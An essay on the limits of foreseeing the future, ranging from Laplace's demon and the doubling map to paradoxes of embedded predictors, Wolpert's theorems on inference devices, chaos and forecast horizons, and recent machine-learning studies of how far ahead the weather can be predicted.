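# Can a finite mind foresee all future events? The limits of knowledge about the distant future

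## What it would mean to foresee every future event

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind could know everything that will happen, and physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have each since taken up part of the question. Its best-known statement is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), where the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything that exists. If it were also vast enough to analyse all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

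According to *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a short essay on the passage, the demon needs laws, data and computation. The demon must know the laws of nature without error and the complete state of the world at one moment, which includes the position and velocity of every particle, as *Strong Determinism* (2022) spells out. It must then complete the calculation.

Laplace did not think people could do the same. He wrote that astronomy gives a "feeble idea" of such an intelligence, but that the human mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from it. His main example of a successful prediction was the return of a comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that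 it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Nobody can make such predictions for most events. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different.

Laplace's remedy for that ignorance is probability. Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, the other two hold only white, and someone is about to draw from C. A person who knows only this should give black a probability of one third. That rises to one half if the person learns that A holds white balls, and to certainty if they learn that B does too, although nothing in urn C has changed. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* concludes that the demon was a straw man and that the real point was the need for probability, and it partly blames Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* for the confusion.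 "Straw man" is a little strong, since Laplace did believe that earlier causes fix every event, including human choices. But the passage opens a book on probability, where it explains why people, who lack the demon's knowledge, need probability.

### Determined but unpredictable

A finite mind here means any reasoner, human or machine, with limited data, precision, memory, computing steps and concepts. The term covers a child, a national weather service and a superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive task). Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. An event is predictable if some reasoner can correctly derive it before it happens. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, which defends Laplace against his modern critics, distinguishes determinism, which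 concerns how nature behaves, from predictability, which concerns what people can observe, analyse and compute.

*The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1993), gives an example that shows how much the two can differ. The process starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. Each number completely determines the next. A one-line formula also gives the result after n doublings, which is the fractional part of the starting number times 2 to the power n.

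In binary, each doubling moves the starting number's digits one place to the left and deletes the one that crosses the point. If someone has measured the start to 20 binary digits, about one part in a million, all of those digits are gone after 20 doublings, and the result could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Getting to 40 doublings requires a measurement about a million times finer. No finite number of digits is enough for the whole sequence, unless the digits happen to follow a rule. A faster computer would not help, because the calculation is already easy.

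Sometimes the digits follow a rule. If the starting value is exactly 2/3, the sequence alternates forever between 1/3 and 2/3, so the millionth term is easy to work out.

So determinism does not make the future predictable to a finite mind. The reverse inference, from predictability to determinism, is more plausible. *Against free will in the contemporary natural sciences* (2016) argues that anyone who predicts a system exactly must have exact deterministic laws to work from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all", since parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable. These claims mostly don't conflict, because the first concerns exact prediction and the second allows less exact prediction. A casino, for example, can forecast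 its yearly takings rather well whether or not its roulette wheels are deterministic.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) raises the more awkward objection that if determinism does not require anyone to be able to predict anything, its defender can always rescue it by adding hidden facts to the present state of the world until they fix whatever happened next. Determinism would then hold in every logically possible universe, which would make it close to empty. That seems a fair complaint about the word "determinism", but the argument about finite minds does not depend on it. If the laws leave some events to chance, no mind can be certain of those events in advance. The interesting case is a world where the laws leave nothing to chance, because finite minds can fail to foresee events there too.

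### Four things "foresee" can mean

People use "foresee" for at least four different achievements, and the doubling sequence is simple enough to show all of them.

Unlike a person who knows only 20 digits of the starting number, the demon can foresee an exact event with certainty, in this case the thousandth number in the sequence to any number of digits.

That person can still have a calibrated probability. Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. With no information about the later digits, one half is a sensible probability that the thousandth number is below one half. However, calibration can only be seen over a series of forecasts. It is also easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is calibrated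 without knowing how any toss will land.

Forecasters can't always rely on good probabilities either. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the starting state from error in the model itself. A forecaster with a perfect model can deal with an uncertain starting state by giving probabilities instead of a single answer. They argue that this doesn't work if the model is nonlinear and its equations differ even slightly from the real dynamics.

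Coarse prediction gives an average, a range or a type of outcome. For almost every starting number, about half of a long run of results will fall below one half. Suppes makes the same kind of point about coins. A thousand tosses can come out in 2 to the power 1,000 different orders, and nobody can say which will occur, yet probability theory contains laws about such sequences that hold with probability one. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend this to simple chaotic systems, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The exact path of such a system cannot be predicted, but its statistics often can. They add that in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably, which makes much coarse prediction impossible too.

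Finally, a mind can know that something is impossible. The doubling sequence will never produce 1.5. No solar eclipse will ever happen at full moon, because the moon is then on the opposite side of the earth from the sun. Such knowledge requires almost no data about the present and is as reliable for the year 2500 as for next month.

### The general argument

With "foresee" in the demon's sense, certainty about exact events, the argument against complete foresight is short.

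1. Every mind in the universe is finite in data, precision, computation and concepts.
2. For every such mind, some future events depend on more than that mind has.
3. So every finite mind fails to foresee some future events.

Few people will dispute premise 1 for data, precision and computation. Even a mind that keeps growing has stored and computed only a finite amount at any given moment. The limit on concepts is less familiar. The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, calls human language "horribly limited" and takes this as a sign of how limited human thought is. A machine might well have concepts that people lack, but it would still have finitely many. A mind cannot assign a probability by name to a possibility it has no concept of, let alone be certain of it.

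The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, because finitude alone proves very little. A person who knows the finite rules of the calendar can name the weekday of any future date, even though there are infinitely many. If the universe only repeated one short cycle, an observer of modest ability standing outside it could foresee everything in it. The argument therefore needs reasons to think that the actual world is harder to predict. There are four independent ones: the predictor is part of the world it predicts, it observes only a little of that world, some processes take too long to compute, and some events depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The first is perhaps the most surprising, since *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) derives the resulting limit on prediction even for a deterministic universe.

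Premise 2 can be true even if no single event is unforeseeable to every mind. An astronomer may foresee an eclipse and miss an election result, while a pollster does the opposite. The conclusion is only that each mind fails to foresee some event.

### From "not all" to "not this one"

Readers of the argument often take away something stronger, usually one of two things.

People can know some things about the distant future, as the full-moon example shows, and the argument does not imply otherwise. Long chains of merely probable steps do become unreliable, and Laplace's book includes a calculation that shows how quickly. If a story passes through twenty witnesses in turn, and each is right with probability 9/10, the chance that it arrives intact is below 1/8. Forecasts of human affairs tend to depend on such chains. But Laplace limited the point to probable reasoning, and noted that in mathematics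 the most distant consequences are as certain as the principles behind them. A forecast becomes less reliable with each doubtful step between now and the event, and the number of years is only a rough guide to the number of steps. Halley predicted that the comet would return some three-quarters of a century after its last visit, and his prediction relied on very few doubtful steps.

The other stronger claim is that no mind can foresee some particular event that the speaker has in view. Here the error is one of logic. Nobody can read every book in a national library in one lifetime, and it does not follow that anyone will have trouble with a given book. In the same way, these three sentences say different things:

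- For every finite mind, there is some event that it does not foresee.
- There is some event that no finite mind foresees.
- No finite mind foresees event E, where E is a named event.

The general argument establishes the first sentence. The second does not follow from it, because different minds may fail to foresee different events. The third does not follow from either, because even if there is an event that no mind can foresee, it may not be E. The doubling sequence has the same structure. A finite predictor fails for most starting numbers but not for 2/3, so anyone who claims that a particular sequence is unpredictable has to say something about its starting number.

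This mistake is common in arguments about technology. For example, someone might argue that because nobody can foresee everything that will happen by 2060, nobody can foresee whether machines will have overtaken human experts by then. The conclusion could be true, but supporting it requires an account of what that event depends on and a reason to think forecasters cannot know this. The argument also needs to specify which kind of foresight it rules out, since forecasters may be unable to predict an event with certainty but still able to estimate its probability reasonably well. It is just as mistaken to conclude that people can date an invention because astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead.

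### Five test cases

Five events are different enough to keep these distinctions honest.

- **An eclipse in 2500.** A few large bodies move under laws that astronomers know very well. This is the same sort of problem as Halley's comet, and the nearest that people come to the demon's position.
- **The weather on a given day next year.** After about 10 days, Heninger and Johnson report, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from the historical climate of the place. The exact forecast is hopeless at a year's distance, and yet nobody packs for July in Cairo as if for snow.
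- **An election in 2060.** Every voter under 34 on that day is still unborn. Deterministic laws would be little practical help, as *Strong Determinism* says even of the next election, because to use them a forecaster would need the exact microscopic state of the universe at some time, and human beings will not be around long enough to collect it.
- **A theorem that nobody has yet proved.** Whether the statement follows from the axioms is already settled, and no future event can alter it. What remains to foresee is whether someone will prove it, when, and by what idea.
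- **The arrival date of a machine that outperforms all experts.** This event will happen once if it happens at all, so there is no run of past cases against which to check a forecaster's calibration. It may also depend on discoveries, money and political decisions all at the same time, and two forecasters who disagree about the date may simply have different machines in mind.

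## Why no predictor can predict everything in a world it belongs to

Every real forecaster is an embedded predictor, which means that it is part of the world it predicts, whereas Laplace's demon observes from outside. The forecaster's measurements, calculations and final answer are physical events that can affect what happens next. An astronomer's answer affects the moon far too little to matter, but an answer can have a large effect on other things. This limits even a predictor with perfect data, unlimited computing power and the true laws of nature.

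### A box that does the opposite

Imagine a box with a red light and a green light, one of which will flash at noon. A predictor has to type its prediction into the box at 11 o'clock. The box is wired to flash whichever color the predictor did not predict.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a box of this kind and stresses that it is ordinary. Newton's laws allow anyone to build one on a tabletop. A completely deterministic computer program that receives a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit does the same thing.

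Both of the predictor's possible answers are wrong, even if it knows the position of every particle in the box and has a million years to study the wiring. A faster computer doesn't help, because the box responds to the answer itself, however the predictor calculated it. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of predictability. In a deterministic world, a predictor that knew the laws and the complete state of the world should be able to calculate which light will flash, yet it cannot give the right answer.

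A predictor that can't give the right answer may still know it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, consider a predictor that types a default answer, say "green", whenever it finds no answer that would come true. Anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out that the red light will flash. But the predictor can't type "red", because then the green light would flash. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) has a similar example, in which Fred Schmidlap reads in a Book of Life what colour socks he will put on and then chooses another. A psychologist could predict the colour correctly, provided Fred never saw the prediction.

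Giving probabilities does little to help a predictor that must announce its answer. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, points out that people who know the probabilities of their own actions could defeat the forecast by always doing the least likely thing. Suppose the box flashes red whenever the predictor gives green a chance above 50%, and green otherwise. The predictor then does best by saying 50%, which is what someone who knew nothing about the box would say. Even that forecast is badly calibrated, because the green light will flash every time. The predictor can safely say only that one of the two lights will flash.

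### From Popper to Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits how well a predictor can foresee its own future. He gave three arguments. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise them, one is that a physical predictor cannot describe its own activity of describing, and another is that it cannot contain enough information about itself to make accurate predictions.

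Popper's other argument draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains a proof of its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer, at some later time, whether all the information it then holds is consistent. Since the computer cannot decide this, he inferred that it also cannot predict now whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. They think Popper himself had doubts about whether his arguments worked.

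In a series of papers that began in 1960, Donald MacKay applied the idea to human choice. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. If the scientist tells her this and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the calculation started from. MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if her brain is a deterministic machine. Rummens and Cuypers object that he set too strict a standard for truth. On his view, a prediction counts as true only if it would hold whether or not she heard and believed it. But events normally depend on earlier events, and hearing a prediction can be one of them.

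In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven described a harder version of the puzzle, in which the predictor keeps its prediction hidden. The person or robot making the choice has the same data as the predictor and can do the same calculations, so it works out the prediction by simulating the predictor, then does the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody can rationally predict the choice from the available information, however good the data and however powerful the computer.

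Patrick Suppes read out a reply in May 1963, two years before Scriven's paper appeared, and published it as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Rummens and Cuypers cite his reply for the point that everything in Scriven's story remains deterministic. They add that Scriven confused what the information implies with what either party can deduce from it, since the information may logically imply the choice even though neither party can carry out the deduction without spoiling it.

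Lewis and Richardson gave a different reply in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), based on the time that the two calculations take. To predict the choice, the predictor must follow the other party's calculation to the end, and the other party must likewise follow the predictor's. Each therefore needs to do more computing than the other. Either could finish if it had a large enough advantage, but they can't both have the advantage, and Scriven's argument requires both to finish.

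Rummens and Cuypers consider a race between a predictor and an opponent that reacts to its prediction, though they do not think time is the real source of the problem. If every calculation takes some time, the faster party wins, but somebody could build a faster opponent for any given predictor. If both are infinitely fast, the prediction flips back and forth forever. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win by waiting until its opponent has no time left to react, but that hardly counts as prediction. To remove the race, they require the prediction to be made at a fixed time well before the event.

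This argument works well for the red and green box, which only has to read a one-word announcement. I would not extend it to every hidden prediction, because an opponent who can't see the prediction has to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation. A predictor with a much more powerful computer could keep its answer secret and be right. Lewis and Richardson's objection therefore weakens Scriven's version of the argument but doesn't affect the red and green box.

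### Why the predictor fails

Everyone agrees that a prediction cannot be correct if the box has read it and is working properly, but they disagree about why.

Rummens and Cuypers say that determinism guarantees predictability only for an observer outside the universe, whose predictions are not events inside it. They explain the difference by counting equations. Let P be the prediction that the embedded predictor types in, and A the colour that flashes. In a deterministic world, the initial state fixes both P and A. An outside observer makes a separate prediction, P*, and can always choose it so that P* = A. The embedded predictor succeeds only if P = A. This adds a third equation for two unknowns that the initial state has already fixed, so there may be no solution. With the defiant box, A is always the opposite of P, so success would require P = not-P.

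Ismael thinks the mistake is to suppose that a part of the world could know the world's total state. She compares the box to stories about time travellers who try to kill their own grandfathers. If a perfect predictor could meet the box, some accident would have to intervene every time, and the universe's initial state would have to contain the preparations for all these accidents. Ordinary deterministic laws don't require this, so she infers that such a predictor cannot exist.

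Her explanation is that no list of past events, however long, determines what happens next in a Newtonian world, because something not on the list could always interfere. The laws give a definite result only if one adds that the list contains everything there is, and a predictor inside the world could collect facts forever without learning this. Relativity makes prediction harder still, because some influences on an event lie outside what a predictor could have observed beforehand.

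I think Ismael is right that no embedded predictor could have the demon's knowledge, but it is less clear that this explains the failure with the box, because knowing how the box behaves doesn't require knowing the total state of the universe. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a related objection to explanations based on imprecise measurement. If a box flashes green as long as a lever is anywhere within a certain range, small errors in the data make no difference, so a predictor could know everything relevant to the box and still have to announce the wrong colour.

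Dorst defends a more surprising explanation, which Ismael once held and later gave up. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including future events. If so, a predictor with a defiant box in its future cannot already know all the laws. This is a large metaphysical commitment to make because of one example. Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible whether or not the Humean view is true, but uses the view to explain why.

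According to Dorst, Gijsbers (2021) finds a clue in the similarity between the box and the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can answer in every case. Syrakos replies that the halting problem sets no time limit, while the box will flash at a known time. That difference is real, but both proofs use the same method of constructing something that does the opposite of what a supposed predictor says.

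Syrakos himself thinks there is very little to explain. Suppose the predictor indicates its answer by pressing a red or a green button, and each button switches on the light of the other colour. The predictor must then predict a system while interfering with it in exactly the way that makes the prediction false. It fails because of these instructions, and the failure reveals nothing special about determinism or free will. Convention also partly determines what counts as a prediction. If everyone agreed that pressing green means "the red light will flash", the same box would make every prediction come true.

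This seems right as a reply to people who hope to find free will in the paradox, but it doesn't remove the limit on prediction. A predictor inside the world it predicts cannot always choose what its answer will affect, and someone who knows its conventions can design a box around them. Syrakos also argues that a physical system cannot perfectly predict itself, even if nobody asks it to defeat its own prediction.

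### Wolpert's theorem

The argument so far requires a box and a predictor that must either announce its prediction or be open to simulation by the box. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a more general result that requires neither. Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, presents the result more simply.

Let U be the set of all possible complete histories of the universe that are consistent with the laws of physics and in which the predictor exists and makes predictions. Any fact about the world is a function on U. For example, the function Γ might represent whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon in each history u.

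Wolpert calls the predictor an inference device, and describes it with two functions on the same set U:

- The **setup**, X(u), is how someone has prepared the device in history u. It can include the data, the program and the question.
- The **conclusion**, Y(u), is the device's final answer in history u. It is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

The device's answer is therefore one more fact about the universe, which is how the mathematics represents an embedded predictor.

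A device **weakly infers** Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "Does Γ have the value γ?" This means that the conclusion Y(u) is correct in every history u where X(u) = x. To infer the state of the sky, a device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another for "Will it be clear?"

This is a lenient test. Wolpert gives the device credit even if it was really working on some other question and got the right answer by accident. He then proves that every device fails the test for some function:

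1. Let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y.
2. One of the questions about Y is "Is Y equal to −1?" The correct answer is yes, or 1, when Y is −1. It is no, or −1, when Y is 1. So the correct answer is always −Y.
3. To infer Y, the device would need a setup x such that Y(u) = −Y(u) in every history with that setup.
4. But Y(u) is either 1 or −1, and neither number equals its own negative. So there is no such setup.

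The device is in the position of a person who has to answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?"

Wolpert extends this limit from a device's knowledge of itself to its knowledge of the universe's future. Suppose the device will display its answer at 11 o'clock. Each state the universe could be in at 11 with "yes" on the display leads, under the laws of physics, to a state at noon. Let H be the set of these noon states. Now suppose someone asks the device, however far in advance, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?"

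If it answers yes, the universe is in one of the states that lead into H, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong. This assumes that different states at 11 never lead to the same state at noon, which is true under Newton's laws. H is a strange collection that nobody would normally ask about, but the defiant box turns the question into an ordinary one. If the question is "Will the green light flash?", a "yes" makes the box flash red and a "no" makes it flash green, so everyone can see at noon that the device was wrong.

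### Why physics and computing power make no difference

The proof assumes only that the device's conclusion has two possible values and belongs to the same universe as whatever the device is meant to infer. The laws of physics help determine which histories are in U, but the proof works for any U in which the device can give both answers.

Wolpert's proof holds even if the predicting device has perfect data, so it makes no difference whether the universe is chaotic. It would still hold if quantum mechanics were false and every event had a definite cause, or if signals could travel faster than light and instantly bring the device information from the most distant galaxy. It holds even in a deterministic universe with a finite number of possible states.

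Greater computing power doesn't help either. Computer scientists use an imaginary computer called a Turing machine to define what a program can calculate, and they sometimes consider more powerful machines, called oracles, that answer questions no program can. Wolpert defines a device by its setups and conclusions, and assumes nothing about how it gets from one to the other. An oracle that gives yes-or-no answers is therefore a pair of functions X and Y, like any other device.

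Wolpert notes that even if someone put the correct answer to a question into the device's program, there would be no general guarantee that the device's conclusion was right. For example, the question might be whether the device will answer "no". If it is going to answer "yes", the correct answer is "no". But if someone loads "no" into the program and the device then gives that answer, the correct answer becomes "yes".

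Combining several of Laplace's demons does not get around the theorem. Suppose a second demon specialises in the questions the first cannot answer correctly, a third specialises in those the second cannot, and an overseer passes each question to the right specialist. Together, the demons and the overseer still have a setup and a final conclusion, so they form a single device, and there is some function which that device cannot correctly predict.

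### Two predictors in one world

A second demon might well be able to infer what the first will say, but Wolpert's next theorem shows that two demons cannot generally do this to each other. He calls two devices distinguishable if any setup of one leaves every setup of the other possible. No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's conclusions.

For example, suppose Bob is asked whether Alice is about to answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is about to answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

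Wolpert also gives an example without people or questions. Each square of a grid contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. A history of this toy universe is one square. The purple device's setup is the choice of a row, and the yellow device's setup is the choice of a column. Each device's conclusion is the direction of the particle of its own color.

The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two particles match in every square of one row and are opposite in every square of another. With the matching row it can correctly answer "Does yellow point up?", and with the opposite row "Does yellow point down?" For the yellow device to also infer the purple one, the grid would need a column of matches and a column of opposites. But the column of matches would cross the row of opposites, and the two particles in that square would have to be both the same and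 different. That is impossible, so the two devices can't infer each other on a grid of any size. The general proof follows the same pattern.

In any group of distinguishable devices, then, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert also considers a stronger relation, in which one device can reproduce another's conclusion for every setup of the other. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

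These results concern guaranteed correctness, but most forecasters would settle for being right most of the time. Wolpert therefore assigns probabilities to the histories in U and measures a device's accuracy. For each question, he takes the setup that works best and scores 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The accuracy is the expected score, averaged over the questions. It is 1 for a device that is always right and 0 for one that guesses by tossing a fair coin.

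Using probabilities doesn't help a device that has to infer its own conclusion. It is always right about "Is my answer yes?" and always wrong about "Is my answer no?", so its accuracy is exactly 0.

Probabilities greatly weaken the theorem about pairs, which *Constraints on physical reality* describes as becoming "barely true". The paper constructs a universe with sixteen histories in which two distinguishable devices infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. It does this by making the combinations of setups that cause errors extremely improbable. Distinguishability requires only that these combinations be possible, and they reduce accuracy very little if they almost never occur.

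A firmer limit returns if the two setups are statistically independent. Suppose each device has two possible setups, −1 and 1, and the probability of setup −1 is α for one device and β for the other. If their accuracies in inferring each other are ε₁ and ε₂, then:

ε₁ε₂ ≤ max |αβk² + αkm + βkn + mn|

Here k = z₁ + z₄ − z₂ − z₃, m = z₂ − z₄ and n = z₃ − z₄, and the maximum is over all sixteen ways of making each of the four z's equal to 0 or 1. When α and β are both one half, this comes to:

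ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4

Two devices reach this limit if each has an accuracy of one half, for instance when each answers one of the two questions about the other perfectly and the remaining one no better than chance. Wolpert compares the limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which restricts how precisely certain pairs of quantities in quantum mechanics can be known together. The resemblance is only formal so far, since his framework has no measure of distance or time.

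### How much the theorem rules out

Wolpert's theorem supports the general argument against complete foresight by showing that every embedded predictor has some question it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. The theorem doesn't identify a single question that no predictor can answer, and where one predictor fails, another may succeed. For example, someone who watches the predictor type "green" at 11 o'clock can be sure that the red light will flash at noon.

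Wolpert proves that in a universe with a countable number of histories, for any quantity with at least three possible values, there is a device that can infer it. The device in his proof has a separate setup for every history, so preparing it in a particular way already fixes everything that happens. No engineer could build such a device. Because the definition of inference is lenient, the result that every device fails somewhere is much more impressive than the result that some device succeeds.

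The theorem also gives little idea of how often predictors fail. In one corollary, Wolpert shows that if a distinguishable device with a genuinely different conclusion can infer your device, there are at least three yes-or-no functions that yours cannot infer. Three is few compared with all the questions people might ask. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about a particular set of questions, not every possible one.

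An eclipse in 2500 is a good example. Rummens and Cuypers discuss the similar case of Jupiter's orbit. The astronomers' computers exert a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but it is too weak to have any practical effect on the orbit. The equation P = A therefore causes no trouble, because A hardly depends on P.

A prediction can be correct even if it strongly affects the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers think that there is generally no correct prediction when the outcome depends on the prediction, which seems too pessimistic to me. A box with two lights can respond to a one-word prediction in only four fixed ways. It can always flash red, always flash green, flash the predicted colour, or flash the opposite colour. A correct prediction exists in every case except the last.

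Predictions of amounts are often easier still. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a party's vote share, and some supporters stay at home if victory looks safe. In an invented example, the actual share is 70% minus 0.4 times the published share. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 46%, but a forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%. Some forecast will always come true as long as the result doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Wolpert makes a similar point against older versions of the argument. He says engineers who work on adaptive control have disproved the claim, made in some of those versions, that a prediction about people cannot allow for the effect of their learning it.

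The pollster still has to know how voters will respond, and nobody knows that for an election in 2060. But this is a lack of data, and it would be as much of a problem if the pollster never published the forecast.

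## How limited observation limits prediction

Every finite mind lacks some of the data it would need to foresee the future, as does a pollster who cannot forecast the election of 2060. Measurements have limited precision, and news of distant events takes time to arrive. Limited precision matters most in chaotic systems, where even small errors soon become large. The delay affects every forecast in principle, but it hardly matters for most events on earth.

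### The forecast horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast small differences grow in a chaotic system. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, the distance between them after a time t is, on average, about:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

This holds as long as the distance is small compared with the range of the system's motion. If λ is positive, the copies separate. Astronomers call 1/λ the Lyapunov time, which is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

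Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ₀ and can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is good enough until δ(t) reaches Δ, which happens after a time:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the typical difference between two randomly chosen states, T is the forecast horizon. Beyond this horizon, a forecast is no more accurate than a simple reference such as the long-run average. In the doubling sequence, λ is ln 2 per step.

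Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, long forecasts require extremely precise measurements. If errors double every two days, making instruments a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Extending the horizon by a year would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about 10 to the power 55. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly. They guess that this happened because computing power grew exponentially while each extra day became exponentially harder to predict.

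Even so, the formula sets no maximum prediction horizon. In a system like this, a mind limited only by the precision of its measurements could predict as far ahead as it liked, provided it could make them precise enough.

### Lorenz's stronger limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is hard to predict because it contains motions of every size, from gusts in a street to storms a thousand kilometres across, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. A denser network of weather stations captures smaller eddies, but forecasts of those eddies go wrong sooner, and the errors then spread to larger motions.

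A geometric series shows why the horizon stays finite. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy of half the size changes in about 0.63 of the time (2 to the power −2/3). Let τ be the time an error takes to spread from motions half as large as the biggest storms to the biggest storms themselves. The step before that took 0.63τ, the one before that 0.63²τ, and so on. Even if the error began at an infinitely small scale, the total time is only:

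τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

As an example with invented numbers, if the biggest storms are 1,000 km across and τ is five days, the horizon can never exceed about 13.5 days. Halving the scale of the observations ten times, from 1,000 km to about 1 km, gives 99% of that time. Perfect sensors at every smaller scale would add about three hours.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect and distinguishes it from the chaos in the three equations Lorenz published in 1963, where errors grow at the same rate however small they are. In a real fluid, the series eventually stops because friction smooths out the smallest eddies, but by then the remaining terms are too small to matter.

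The argument shows how a finite limit could arise, but it gives no reliable figure for the atmosphere. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms. They also note that Lorenz later acknowledged this criticism.

### Is the limit for weather really two weeks?

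Vonich and Hakim instead trace the familiar two-week estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Meteorologists extrapolated the estimate from that rate. More detailed models have raised it only a little. One study found that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers treat one simulation as the real atmosphere and try to predict it with a slightly altered copy. The errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

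Coarse predictions stay accurate for longer than detailed ones. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes earlier work that put the limit for predicting large-scale pressure patterns at two to three weeks for a particular place and day, and at three to four weeks for averages over wider areas and periods of up to 16 days.

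Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. They started a forecast twice a day throughout 2020, 732 in all, and compared each with the actual weather. They calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the starting state slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first for two-day forecasts and then for progressively longer ones. The final adjustments were about as large as the errors meteorologists expect in such data.

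The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the procedure to 32 days. By the usual standard, those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was still statistically detectable at 33 days. Vonich and Hakim reason that if errors in small eddies always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state could have produced forecasts that stayed useful for so long. They suspect, then, that small-scale errors only weakly affect large-scale weather.

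All of these were forecasts of the past, and the method works only once the outcome is known. The doubling sequence shows how much knowing the outcome helps. Each result reveals one more binary digit of the starting number, depending on whether the result is above or below one half. After watching 40 results, anyone can reconstruct 40 digits and "predict" all the results perfectly, but they could not have done so beforehand. Vonich and Hakim claim only that improved starting states exist, and say that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time.

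Even that claim has become less certain. The same starting states reduced the four-day forecast error of another neural network, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested GraphCast forecasts from 36 starting dates in 2017. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the error over ten days by 79%. Keeping the starting state fixed and slightly altering the network for each date reduced it by 76%, so a good fit doesn't show whether the data or the model was wrong. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved the forecast of a second model, Pangu-Weather, the reduction in GraphCast's error attributed to the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%.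 They now say that possible overfitting, meaning adjustments that fit one stretch of weather without correcting anything real, "raises uncertainty" about their earlier conclusion.

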